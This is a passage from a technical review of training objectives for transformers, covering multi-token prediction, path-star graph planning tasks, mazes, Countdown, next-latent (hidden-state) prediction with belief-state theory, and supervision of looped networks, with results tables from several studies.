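The arithmetic task uses polynomials with five coefficients, each a whole number from 0 to 6. Each coefficient is replaced by its remainder after division by 7, and powers of X above the fourth are discarded. The operations are negation, addition, multiplication and composition, which substitutes one polynomial into another. For example, (X + 3) × (X + 5) equals X² + 8X + 15, which becomes X² + X + 1 because 8 and 15 both leave a remainder of 1. Negating the result is a second operation and gives 6X² + 6X + 6. The network reads a whole expression and must output the coefficients of the final polynomial.

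Gloeckle and colleagues trained networks with 30 million and 100 million parameters on expressions containing one to five operations, in equal proportions. They then tested the networks on 2,000 expressions for each number of operations, including numbers above five. Multi-token prediction gave higher accuracy both within the trained range and beyond it, and changing the objective improved accuracy more than tripling the size of the network did. However, they describe the accuracies above five operations as low in absolute terms.

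More operations do not always make a longer chain, either. The expression (a + b) × (c + d) has three operations, but neither addition depends on the other, so K = 2. Some test expressions with six operations would therefore have chains no longer than those in training.

It is also unclear why the extra heads helped. While the network writes its answer, the tokens ahead are the remaining coefficients of the same final polynomial, so the heads supply no labels for intermediate results. The researchers tested the hypothesis that the heads train the network to share computation between positions. They inserted five or ten blank "pause" tokens before the answer, which let every network do more computation. Multi-token prediction kept its advantage, but the gap did not clearly change, so the test was inconclusive.

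The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary text and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems for which the models wrote out their reasoning. Two-token prediction was clearly ahead of next-token prediction after 200 billion training tokens, but behind it after 500 billion. Four-token prediction was worse at both points. The researchers suggest that extra predictions help a model form useful internal mechanisms from limited data, then hinder it once those mechanisms exist. This fits the results of a simpler test, in which small networks learned to complete a repeated name much better with two-token prediction, but the advantage disappeared by 100 million parameters. On programming problems, however, the benefit grew with model size. None of these tests separated problems by the number of steps, so they do not show whether predicting several tokens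 helps with longer chains.

### The path-star graph and its shortcut

Path-finding shows more clearly what next-token prediction can miss. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task around the path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead away from one start node. The network reads the edges in shuffled order, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and then has to write the path from start to goal.

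A small instance has two arms, 4 → 7 → 2 → 8 and 4 → 9 → 5 → 3. The network might read the edges in this order:

5→3, 4→7, 2→8, 9→5, 7→2, 4→9

With start 4 and goal 3, the correct path is 4, 9, 5, 3. If G stands for the edge list and the question, next-token training uses the loss:

loss = −log p(9 | G, 4) − log p(5 | G, 4, 9) − log p(3 | G, 4, 9, 5)

The last two terms are easy. Once the network has read 9, it can find the one edge that starts at 9 and copy its other end, 5. It gets from 5 to 3 in the same way, without using the goal. The first term is hard because edges lead from 4 to both 7 and 9. To choose correctly, the network has to work backwards from the goal, 3, to 5 and then to 9. That takes two lookups before it writes anything, so K = 2 for the first choice.

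Bachmann and Nagarajan named the easy method the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once a network has learned it, predicting the later nodes no longer trains the network to work backwards. Only predicting the first node can still do that, and guessing between two arms leaves the loss on that node at log 2, about 0.69. At test time, the network picks 7 about half the time and then follows that wrong arm accurately to its end.

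The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba network on 200,000 graphs. They also tried teacherless training, which replaces the correct path in the input with blanks, and reversed training. Reversed training keeps teacher forcing but has the network write the path from goal to start, so finding each node takes a single lookup. The table shows the share of paths that GPT-2 got completely right. Arm lengths include the start node.

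| Graph | Next-token | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Next-token training did about as well as choosing an arm at random. Networks that received the correct first node wrote the rest almost perfectly, even on paths of length 40, so compounding error did not cause the failure. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, except on the 20-arm graphs. Teacherless training succeeded on some graphs, and on these GPT-2 learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests it worked backwards. But without the easy method, networks often failed even to fit the training data. The small transformer solved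 only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue for why the first node is so hard to learn alone. Suppose the network has to combine l operations, each from a set of C candidates, and one wrong operation ruins the answer. A partly correct combination then does not lower the loss, so the network has to search through about Cˡ combinations, or 10,000 with ten candidates and four steps. They acknowledge that the argument can fail when every step uses the same operation, as every step does here, because a network biased towards repeating one operation only has to find that one.

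Every test graph had the same number of arms and the same arm length as the training graphs. The failure is therefore more basic than a failure on longer chains, and the successes show only that networks handled new graphs of a familiar size.

### Repairs that keep next-token prediction

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes that the path-star result is evidence against using next-token prediction to teach planning. He attributes the failure to how the task supplies its supervision. He argues that the network needs practice on easier parts of the same backward search, and that removing the shortcut is not essential.

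In the small graph, if training hides the 9 in the path, the network can no longer reach 5 by following an edge from 9. It can still find 5 by taking one step back from the goal, which is the first half of the search it needs to find 9. Hiding tokens therefore gives the network a K = 1 version of a K = 2 problem. Using 5 as the goal in some training examples has the same effect, because one step back then leads to 9.

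Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers on 100 million freshly generated examples and confirmed that the unmodified task still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. Several changes made it learnable:

- masking or replacing some of the path tokens that the network reads;
- training the network to rank all the remaining path nodes in order, above every node off the path;
- training on graphs whose arms branch, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs;
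- using a random node on the arm as the goal;
- mixing graphs of different sizes.

Every method except ranking still trains the network to predict only the next token. Using a random node as the goal and mixing sizes also leave the shortcut available, which supports his claim that the shortcut alone does not explain the failure.

In one unsuccessful repair, Frydenlund had networks write a list before the path, pairing the first node of each arm with its last. The networks learned to list the first nodes in the right order but could not match them to their ends, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The matching requires only following edges from one end of an arm to the other, not choosing between arms. He concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm internally, and that "planning" is a misleading name for it. The list was a written trace that left out every step between the two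 ends. When networks instead wrote the whole arm backwards first, they learned the task easily.

Frydenlund tried graphs with two to five arms of up to 15 nodes each, and every method eventually failed as the graphs grew. Mixing sizes in training helped networks learn those sizes, and training on branching arms tested a change of shape, but neither experiment tested networks on arms longer than those in training.

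### How a second prediction leads to backward search

Multi-token prediction can provide the same kind of easier practice. In the small graph, after reading only the start node, the first head has to predict 9 and the second has to predict 5. Finding 5 takes one lookup back from the goal, and finding 9 takes two.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that one extra head could be enough. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a network with two heads reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while next-token prediction stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. They also tested a binary tree, in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so following an edge no longer reveals the answer. Next-token prediction began to learn this task, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, especially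 with little data or a small network. This is consistent with Frydenlund's view that removing the shortcut is only part of the explanation.

Their theory covers a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes. Consider the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, with goal 0 and start 3. The network reads ten tokens:

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The last two are the goal and the start, and the correct next node is 6. A network can find it in two stages:

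1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The last position picks up the goal, 0. The earlier 0, in the edge 6→0, picks up 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for a match to the 0 it has picked up. It finds the 0 in the edge list and reads off the 6 stored there.

The extra head makes the first stage easy to learn. The head predicts the token two ahead, which on a three-node path is the goal, and the goal is always in the second-to-last position. In the simplified model, this head takes its input directly from the first layer, so its loss trains that layer to copy the previous token regardless of the second layer's state. Once the first layer does this, the second only has to learn to match equal tokens. Huang and colleagues prove that training in these two phases reaches the solution.

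With next-token prediction alone, the first layer is corrected only through the second, which initially spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list and never in the position just before the last. At the start of training, putting more attention on the previous token therefore lowers the average probability of the right answer. The rate of change is (1/10) × (1/648 − 1/100), or about −0.0008. For attention to any token further back, the rate is about +0.0004. Training therefore starts by moving the first layer away from the behaviour it needs, even though the same network could represent the solution.

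The failure that Huang and colleagues found on three-node paths may partly reflect their simplified network. In the standard design, the extra heads sit on top of the whole trunk and do not read the first layer directly. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also expected three-node paths to be easy under ordinary teacher forcing, because the answer is the node before the goal. On longer paths, the token two ahead of the start is no longer the goal.

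A standard eight-layer transformer behaved similarly when trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes. With three prediction heads, it reached 100% accuracy and attended mainly to the goal in its third and fourth layers when choosing the first node. With next-token prediction, it fitted 97% of the training examples but solved only 20% of the test graphs, and it attended mainly to the start. The training and test graphs were again the same size.

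Predicting only a few tokens ahead may not be enough for longer arms. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on two-arm graphs with arm lengths of 6 and 8. Multi-token prediction failed to generalise on both and did worse on the longer arms, where even four extra heads did not solve the task. A single extra head that predicted which nodes would appear later in the path, regardless of order, gave perfect accuracy at both lengths. One possible reason is that the nodes closest to the goal are the easiest to find by working backwards, and a short prediction window from the start does not reach them. Each network was tested on the length it trained on, so the result shows how hard longer arms are to learn but does not test whether a network can extend to arms longer than those it practised.

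### Countdown

Graphs are a narrow test, so Huang and colleagues also used Countdown, a number game that researchers use to test several other training objectives, including next-hidden-state prediction. The player receives a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach the target. With 11, 14, 40 and 97 and a target of 19, one solution is:

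(97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 57 / 3 = 19

In the game, as in the path-star graph, the first move depends on later ones. Subtracting 40 from 97 only makes sense if the player has seen that 57 divided by 3 gives 19.

Huang and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter network on a million problems, with all inputs and intermediate results below 100. The network solved 60.3% of the test problems when trained with next-token prediction and 60.4% with two-token prediction. The best result was 64.9%, with seven tokens. They reported the highest accuracy each network reached during training, which makes differences of this size harder to interpret.

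The gain was much larger on 3-SAT, where the network must assign true or false to variables so that every clause in a logical formula holds. With seven variables and 45 clauses, next-token prediction solved 10.4% of problems, two-token prediction 28.2% and seven-token prediction 87.5%. Seven tokens may be enough to cover the whole assignment, which would fit Mahajan and colleagues' finding that the prediction must reach far enough ahead. The researchers kept the problem format fixed in both tasks, so these results are also for new problems, not longer ones.

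### Joining paths that training kept apart

In the path-star task, the graph is part of the question. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead studied a network that must learn one graph from example paths and store it in its weights. If training includes paths from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, can the network find one?

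They used random graphs of 100 nodes whose edges never form a loop. Training covered every edge and paths for 10% of the connected start–goal pairs, and testing used the other 90%. They sorted the test pairs into four degrees. A pair has degree 0 if some training path to the goal passed through the start, degree 1 if none did but one passed through a neighbour of the start, and degree 2 if the closest node on such a path is two edges from the start. All other pairs have degree 3.

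| Training target | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next token | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| two tokens, separate heads | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.4% | 36.1% |
| two tokens, intermediate node injected | 94.1% | 90.0% | 69.5% | 39.3% |
| the same, with a six-layer transfer module | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 43.8% |

Suppose training includes the path P → Q → R → T and, separately, the edge A → R, but no path to T through A. Predicting the node two steps ahead can still teach the network that A is a useful stop on the way to T. In the researchers' design, the network first scores the possible next nodes, and a "transfer layer" converts those scores into a prediction for the node after that. The transfer layer gradually learns the graph's edges, including Q → R and A → R. When the network is at P with goal T, the correct node two steps ahead is R. To make R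 more probable, training raises the scores of the nodes that lead to R, including A.

The same correction can also teach the network a false edge from P to A. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in a simplified network whose transfer layer held the true edges. Routes that the network could only infer this way received an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.63 for observed routes and about zero for the rest. False edges received 0.16, compared with 1.90 for true ones. The benefit was larger than the damage, at least in that network.

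Early in training, the transfer layer has to work from poor predictions of the next node. To address this, the researchers used next-token injection, which adds a representation of the true next node, Q, to the hidden vector before the transfer layer predicts R. This made the learned edges much clearer, raising the gap between the average weights of true edges and non-edges from 0.83 to 4.06. Revealing the intermediate node helps here, although hiding it helped on path-star graphs, probably because the network finds the edges in a different place. In the path-star task, a revealed node lets the network copy the answer from the question. Here the question contains no edges, and the network learns that the edge from Q to R exists by seeing Q followed by R.

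The plain version with separate heads was less dependable. On graphs of 300 nodes, two-token prediction did worse than next-token prediction until the researchers widened the network's vectors. On Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, Gloeckle and colleagues' design scored slightly below next-token prediction at every amount of training data. With the most data, it scored 76.3%, compared with 77.9% for next-token prediction and 85.7% for injection with a six-layer transfer module.

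Higher degrees require the network to join more pieces of knowledge, so they resemble longer chains more than a new path-star graph does. But the researchers split the training and test data by start and goal, not by path length. The results show that the network can find routes between new pairs, but they don't show whether it can write paths longer than those it practised.

### Mazes

Multi-step prediction also brought large gains on mazes. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) used an objective that hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. The network therefore practises predicting forwards and backwards over gaps of many sizes. At test time, it still writes the path one token at a time from start to goal.

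For each grid size, the researchers trained a network with 8 million parameters on 100,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 new ones. Each maze had only one route that did not backtrack, and a path counted as correct only if every token was right.

| Grid | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 45.2% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Masked multi-step prediction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |

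Nolte and colleagues also compared masking with step labels on a second kind of maze. Earlier researchers had trained next-token models to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. On 30 × 30 mazes, their 175-million-parameter model found 70.2% of the paths. The 8-million-parameter network trained with masking found 85.5% without training on search steps. Better use of the path can evidently make up for a lack of step labels, though Nolte and colleagues took the 70.2% from the earlier publication rather than rerunning that model.

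It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead. Random masking also trains the network to predict backwards, and it turns one maze into many exercises. On Frydenlund's account, those exercises would help because they include easier parts of the same search. The architectures also differed, with a separate encoder for the input in the masked network and a single stack of layers in the next-token network. The researchers chose the single stack because it worked better for next-token prediction.

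Larger mazes have longer paths, but each network was tested on mazes of the same size it trained on. The table therefore doesn't show whether masked prediction extends to longer chains than those in training.

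## Predicting the model's own next hidden state

Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict more tokens, whereas next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues developed, trains it to predict its own next hidden state. The aim is to make a transformer keep a running summary of what it has read, as a recurrent network must. Ordinary training does not require such a summary, because a transformer can look back at any earlier token. When a problem applies one rule repeatedly, the ideal summary is the problem's current state, and a network that kept it up to date could in principle apply the rule any number of times. The method improved results on several reasoning tasks at lengths seen in training. In the one test with much longer chains, the transformer failed, but the small network that helps to train it succeeded.

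### The loss in full

As before, h₀ is the hidden state after the transformer has read x₀, and the small network g estimates the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. The hidden state comes from the transformer's last layer, and g has three layers of its own. With a rollout of two steps, g makes its second estimate from its first:

ĥ₁ = g(h₀, x₁)

ĥ₂ = g(ĥ₁, x₂)

The loss has three parts:

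loss = −log p(x₁ | h₀)
  + λ₁ · ½ · [ D(h₁, ĥ₁) + D(h₂, ĥ₂) ]
  + λ₂ · ½ · [ KL(p(· | h₁), p(· | ĥ₁)) + KL(p(· | h₂), p(· | ĥ₂)) ]

The top line is ordinary next-token prediction. D is the distance between the real and estimated vectors. It grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones, so a few bad estimates do not dominate the loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the next-token predictions that the output layer computes from the real and estimated vectors. For a rollout of d steps, both bracketed terms become averages over d estimates, and training repeats the calculation from every position in the text.

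The stop-gradient applies to h₁ and h₂ where they serve as targets, to keep the network from making its vectors alike. Training can still change h₀, the input to g, so the transformer learns to put into h₀ the information g uses to predict h₁. The next-token term also discourages identical vectors, because they can't predict different tokens. Even so, Teoh and colleagues found the stop-gradient essential for high accuracy on Countdown and path-star graphs. They also freeze the output layer in the KL term, so that training has to improve the estimated vector instead of changing how the output layer decodes it.

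### Belief states

The theory behind the method concerns belief states. A hidden state is a belief state if it contains everything in the text so far that matters for predicting what comes next. More exactly, some procedure must be able to use the hidden state alone to generate continuations with the same probabilities they have given the full text. For a taxi following directions, the current intersection and the destination would be enough, without the route taken so far.

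Next-token prediction does not guarantee that a transformer learns belief states. Suppose every sequence is either A C A or B C B. The second token is always C, so the transformer can compute the same hidden state for A and B without increasing its loss, and attend to the first token when it predicts the third. Next-latent prediction prevents this. The hidden state after C must differ between the two sequences, and g must produce it from only the previous hidden state and C, so the previous hidden state must already distinguish A from B.

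Teoh and colleagues prove that every hidden state is a belief state if two conditions hold throughout the sequence:

- **next-token consistency**: the output layer gives the next token its true probability given the whole text so far;
- **transition consistency**: from a hidden state and the next token, g produces the hidden state that the transformer computes after reading that token.

The proof works backwards from the end of a sequence of T tokens. When only the last token remains, next-token consistency is enough to predict it. Now suppose that hₖ₊₁ is a belief state. Starting from hₖ, the output layer can generate xₖ₊₁ with the right probability, and g can then compute hₖ₊₁. Since hₖ₊₁ is enough to generate the rest, hₖ is a belief state too:

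P(xₖ₊₁, …, x_T | hₖ) = P(xₖ₊₁ | hₖ) × P(xₖ₊₂, …, x_T | hₖ₊₁)

The same reasoning then applies to hₖ₋₁, and so on back to the start. The argument uses only one-step estimates, so longer rollouts add training signal but don't strengthen the guarantee.

The theorem applies to a network that meets both conditions perfectly, and does not show that training will produce one. It also starts from the end of a sequence of fixed length, so it guarantees nothing about longer sequences. It does not guarantee a compact summary either, since a vector that stored the entire text would also qualify.

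### The belief state transformer

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) had already obtained the same guarantee, but with more computation. It trains two transformers together. One reads the text forwards up to some point, and the other reads backwards from the end to a later point. The model uses the two resulting vectors to predict the token just after the opening part and the token just before the closing part. If these predictions are perfect, the forward vector is a belief state, because the model can use it to generate the continuation in reverse, from the last token to the first.

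Hu and colleagues also proved that multi-token prediction with separate heads does not guarantee belief states. For example, suppose 00 and 11 are equally likely after A, and 01 and 10 are equally likely after B. After either letter, each digit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Heads that predict the digits separately can therefore be optimal without distinguishing A from B.

At test time, the backward transformer receives an empty text and the model generates from left to right as usual. The model solved all three sizes of path-star graph that Hu and colleagues tried, including one with two arms of 20 nodes, where predicting the whole path at once failed. Removing either the backward transformer or the previous-token target reduced accuracy to that of choosing an arm at random. Training on goals partway along the arm did not make next-token prediction succeed, although it later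 worked for Frydenlund, so whether it helps seems to depend on the training setup.

The belief state transformer is slow to train because it uses pairs of opening and closing parts of a text, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. In a language-modelling test by Teoh and colleagues, it completed 0.89 training steps per second using only a tenth of the pairs. Next-latent prediction with a one-step rollout completed 3.09 steps per second, the same as ordinary next-token training.

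### Results on routes, arithmetic and graphs

Teoh and colleagues used random taxi routes through Manhattan to test whether a network forms a consistent map. The routes come from a dataset that Vafa and colleagues released in 2024. The network reads a start, a destination and a series of turns, but never sees the map. The methods compared include joint multi-token prediction, which gives the network the tokens in between when it predicts a later one. All the methods that look more than one step ahead used eight steps.

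| Training target | Valid routes | Sequence compression | Effective latent rank | Valid after detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

Sequence compression measures how often the network produces the same continuation after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A perfect map would score 1. Effective latent rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary, so a lower number means a more compact summary. The detour score comes from a test that replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one 75% of the time.

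Every network chose legal turns almost perfectly on familiar routes, so next-token accuracy did not distinguish them. Next-latent prediction did best overall, but ordinary multi-token prediction matched it on detours and came close on rank and valid routes. Its clearest advantage over multi-token prediction was in compression. None of these results concern longer chains, since the training routes had 100 steps and the shortest routes between test pairs had at most 50. The researchers set this limit so that failures would reflect a faulty map and not the difficulty of planning further ahead.

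On Countdown, the number game from the previous section, the networks trained on 500,000 problems. Next-token training solved 33.1% of test problems and the belief state transformer solved 42.3%. The other methods' results depended on how far ahead they looked. In the table, d is the number of steps beyond the next token for the multi-token methods, and the length of the rollout for next-latent prediction.

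| Training target | d = 1 | d = 4 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-token | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| joint multi-token | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| next-latent | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

Next-latent prediction was 15.6 points ahead of multi-token prediction at d = 1, but only 1.4 points ahead at d = 8, so its main advantage on this task is that it gets most of the benefit from a short rollout. This fits the theory, in which one-step estimates are enough to pass information about later tokens back to earlier hidden states. The distance term contributed more than the KL term. At d = 1, accuracy was 50.7% when the KL term was removed and 38.2% when the distance term was removed.

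Most errors appeared in the last equation, where the networks put the target number on the right even when the arithmetic was wrong. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign of poor planning, since a network that has chosen the wrong first step has no valid way to finish. But the gains may depend heavily on the setup. In Huang and colleagues' version, next-token training already solved most problems, and looking further ahead added little. All of Teoh and colleagues' problems, in training and testing, had four numbers and a three-equation solution, so K never exceeded 3.

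Next-latent prediction had its largest advantage on path-star graphs. It solved close to 100% of new graphs in each of three sizes (two arms of length 10, five arms of length 5 and seven arms of length 7). No other method did this for all three sizes, and the belief state transformer began to fail on the seven-arm graphs. This test was harder than the one the belief state transformer had passed earlier, because it used a fixed set of 200,000 training graphs and twice as many possible node labels. However, the researchers lengthened the rollout to match the arms, so g was always trained as far as the goal, and they tested each network on the size of graph it had trained on.

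### Language modelling

The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on eight standard benchmarks without further training. Average accuracy was 58.82% with next-token training, 58.79% with a one-step rollout and 59.21% with a two-step rollout. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns real text a higher probability, got slightly worse on the training corpus, rising from 10.52 to 10.88. Multi-token prediction with the same horizon raised it to 11.00.

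Next-latent prediction appeared to make hidden states more informative about distant text. In tests on short children's stories, the researchers froze each trained network and fitted a simple linear predictor to its hidden states. Tokens up to 20 positions ahead were easier to predict from the next-latent network's hidden states than from any other network's.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) independently tested the objective on models trained on 10 million words. The objective improved accuracy on five of seven language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. Changing the attention mechanism affected grammar results more than changing the objective did.

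The KL term may also be useful without hidden-state targets. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) shows that ordinary multi-token training already contains a signal that pulls each extra head towards the prediction the model will make once it has read the tokens in between. The rest of the training signal depends on which token actually occurred and is much noisier. Removing this noisier part from the updates to the heads and the trunk improved next-token perplexity and benchmark accuracy at every size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

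### Better hidden-state predictions without better answers

A hidden state can become much easier to predict without making the model better at solving problems. Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on written solutions with a special token between reasoning steps. Call the hidden states at these tokens z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. An extra loss made each move from one to the next point in the same direction as the move before it:

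loss = 1 − cos(zₖ − zₖ₋₁, zₖ₊₁ − zₖ)

The cosine is 1 when the two moves point in the same direction. If they are also equally long, the next hidden state is zₖ + (zₖ − zₖ₋₁), so extrapolating in a straight line from the last two states predicts it exactly. Unlike g, this forecast doesn't use the next step's text.

| Training | Error one step ahead | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 0.955 | 68.8% |
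| next-token loss only | 0.600 | 73.0% |
| with extra loss at random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9% |
| with extra loss at step boundaries | 0.006 | 73.0% |
| extra loss at step boundaries only | 0.006 | 69.3% |

The error is the squared distance between the predicted and true hidden states, divided by the true state's squared length. Applying the loss at step boundaries made the forecast 168 times more accurate than the original model's. But the model solved 963 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same number as after plain fine-tuning. Yuan also found that the smoothness of the path through hidden states did not distinguish correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones.

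The forecasts carried information that the model used. The output layer's most likely token was the same for a forecast one step ahead as for the real hidden state in 93.4% of cases, but this agreement fell to 34.1% three steps ahead. However, each forecast concerns what the model is about to write, which may be wrong, and the hidden states can change as smoothly in a wrong solution as in a correct one.

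Anchoring multi-token prediction in hidden states brought small improvements. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) return to a problem from their earlier work on path-finding, where a network trained to look two steps ahead learned some false edges. A simple linear model trained on the paths A → C → E and B → D → E made the same mistake and strengthened a nonexistent link from A to D.

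Their remedy adds a target to each extra head. The head that predicts two tokens ahead uses a vector computed without the intermediate token. Training pulls this vector towards the hidden state that the transformer computes after processing the intermediate token, and towards the embedding of the token the head has to predict. That hidden state reflects the step that the path took, so the head gets some information about the step it skips. Next-latent prediction is different because g receives the intermediate token as an input.

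On a random graph of 100 nodes, the total probability the network gave to legal next moves fell from 99.5% with next-token training to 98.5% when it predicted four tokens. Anchoring raised this to 99.0%, still below next-token training. On Manhattan routes, predicting eight tokens with anchoring gave 99.8% valid routes, compared with 99.5% without anchoring and 99.3% for next-token training. After random detours, the figures were 73.3%, 71.6% and 69.2%, respectively. Each detour score is uncertain by about 1.4 points, so the benefit of anchoring over plain multi-token prediction could be due to chance. These scores are not comparable with those of Teoh and colleagues, whose networks trained on random routes instead of shortest ones. The new start–destination pairs also don't test routes longer than those in training.

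### Running the small network past its training length

In two results, networks trained with next-latent prediction go beyond what they practised. The first comes from using g to speed up text generation. Starting from a real hidden state, the output layer proposes a token and g estimates the next hidden state, and these two steps repeat to produce a draft. The transformer then checks the whole draft in one pass. Teoh and colleagues found that, after training on two-step rollouts, the transformer accepted an average of 4.59 drafted tokens on Wikipedia text and 4.86 on books, not counting the first token, which it always accepts. It accepted some ten-token drafts in full, and generation became up to 3.3 times faster.

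So g remains useful when it runs for more steps than it practised. But the transformer accepts drafts that agree with its own predictions, so acceptance doesn't test whether the reasoning is correct. Predicting a few words of ordinary text also doesn't usually require applying one rule repeatedly. On code, the average was only 2.83 tokens, and multi-token prediction trained to look four tokens ahead did better.

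The other result does test longer chains. Each input token is a rearrangement of five items, such as swapping the first two and also the last two, and the network has to output the order of the items after every token. The rearrangements come from a set of 60, the group A₅. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of K = 12 rearrangements and tested them on K = 36. For next-latent prediction, they used only the next-token and distance terms with one-step estimates, so g was never trained to run on its own output.

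Neither transformer could handle the longer sequences, though the one trained with next-latent prediction did better within the first 12 tokens. The network g, which had fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer, was over 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens. It started from the transformer's hidden state after the first token, then processed the remaining tokens by itself.

The transformers' failure is only weak evidence against the objective. According to a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task at every length. Even a two-layer network trained directly on 36 tokens failed. The test therefore doesn't show whether next-latent prediction would help a transformer with enough layers for longer chains.

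The success of g is also hard to attribute to the hidden-state objective alone. The tokens give g the next operation but not the resulting order, so g must compute each new state. But the transformer was trained on the correct order after every token, so step labels shaped the hidden states that g learned to predict. The network g is also recurrent and applies the same update once per token, which suits this task well. In *Beyond Memorization*, a one-layer LSTM learned similar running products. Teoh and colleagues compare g only with transformers, so a recurrent network trained directly on the labels might have done just as well.

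A closely related method gives some support for both explanations. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (Kumar and Isola, 2026) trains a transformer to compress the past into a fixed-size memory that a second transformer can use to predict the future. A recurrent network learns to compute the next memory from the current one and the next token, one step at a time. On several synthetic tasks, this worked better than the usual method of running the recurrent network over the whole sequence and correcting every step together. So the objective can help recurrent networks learn, at least at the lengths they train on.

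One of these tasks was to report the top item of a stack after each addition or removal. The transformer that supplied the memories was more accurate than the recurrent network at the trained lengths, but the recurrent network did much better on longer sequences. Kumar and Isola attribute this to the design, since a recurrent network updates a fixed-size state while a transformer keeps adding to what it has stored.

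Before this test, they had to correct a form of compounding error, because the recurrent network had practised only on the transformer's memories. They ran the network on its own memories and trained it to return to the transformer's. On story text, 300 of these training steps after 150,000 ordinary ones cut the loss from 2.5 to 0.5. Teoh and colleagues' network g didn't need this correction on A₅, possibly because a small error in its vector does not necessarily change which of the 60 arrangements the vector represents.

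Kumar and Isola warn that the recurrent network may still inherit the limits of the transformer that teaches it, and that their method does not supervise the intermediate steps of reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) supervises these steps by training hidden states on labelled steps.

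## Looped networks: supervising the last step, every step or the true intermediate states

Step labels can also train the hidden states of a looped network. If each loop through its shared layers applies the rule once, the network needs no tokens to record its progress and can run more loops on a longer chain. The training loss can check the output after the last loop only or after every loop, and checking every loop requires a target for the early ones. For the five-cell ring, with 00100 as input and three loops to reach x₃, the possible targets are:

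| Supervision | After loop 1 | After loop 2 | After loop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| last loop only | – | – | 11011 |
| final answer at every loop | 11011 | 11011 | 11011 |
| true intermediate states | 01010 | 10001 | 11011 |

Papers use very similar names for the two kinds of per-loop supervision, which reward different behaviour. Requiring 11011 after one loop rewards a network for learning the parity formula for x₃ instead of the rule, whereas a network trained to output 01010, then 10001, then 11011 can apply the rule once per loop. Some studies have found that supervising every loop harms performance on longer chains, while others rely on it to reach them. The difference in labels explains much of this disagreement, but it does not show that true intermediate labels let a network handle longer chains than final answers alone.

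### A looped network on three tasks

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Chen, whose network loops a single transformer block with fewer than a million parameters. Each loop computes a candidate vector for every position and mixes it with the previous one:

h(t) = z · candidate + (1 − z) · h(t−1)

The network learns the gate z, which starts at about 0.12, so each loop initially keeps 88% of the old vector. This helps the training signal travel from the last loop back to the first. Over 16 loops, the direct path preserves 0.88¹⁶, or about 13%, of the signal. Starting the gate at 0.5 would preserve less than 0.002%. Without the gate, average accuracy on longer graph problems fell only from 75% to 71%, but individual runs ranged from 62% to 76%.

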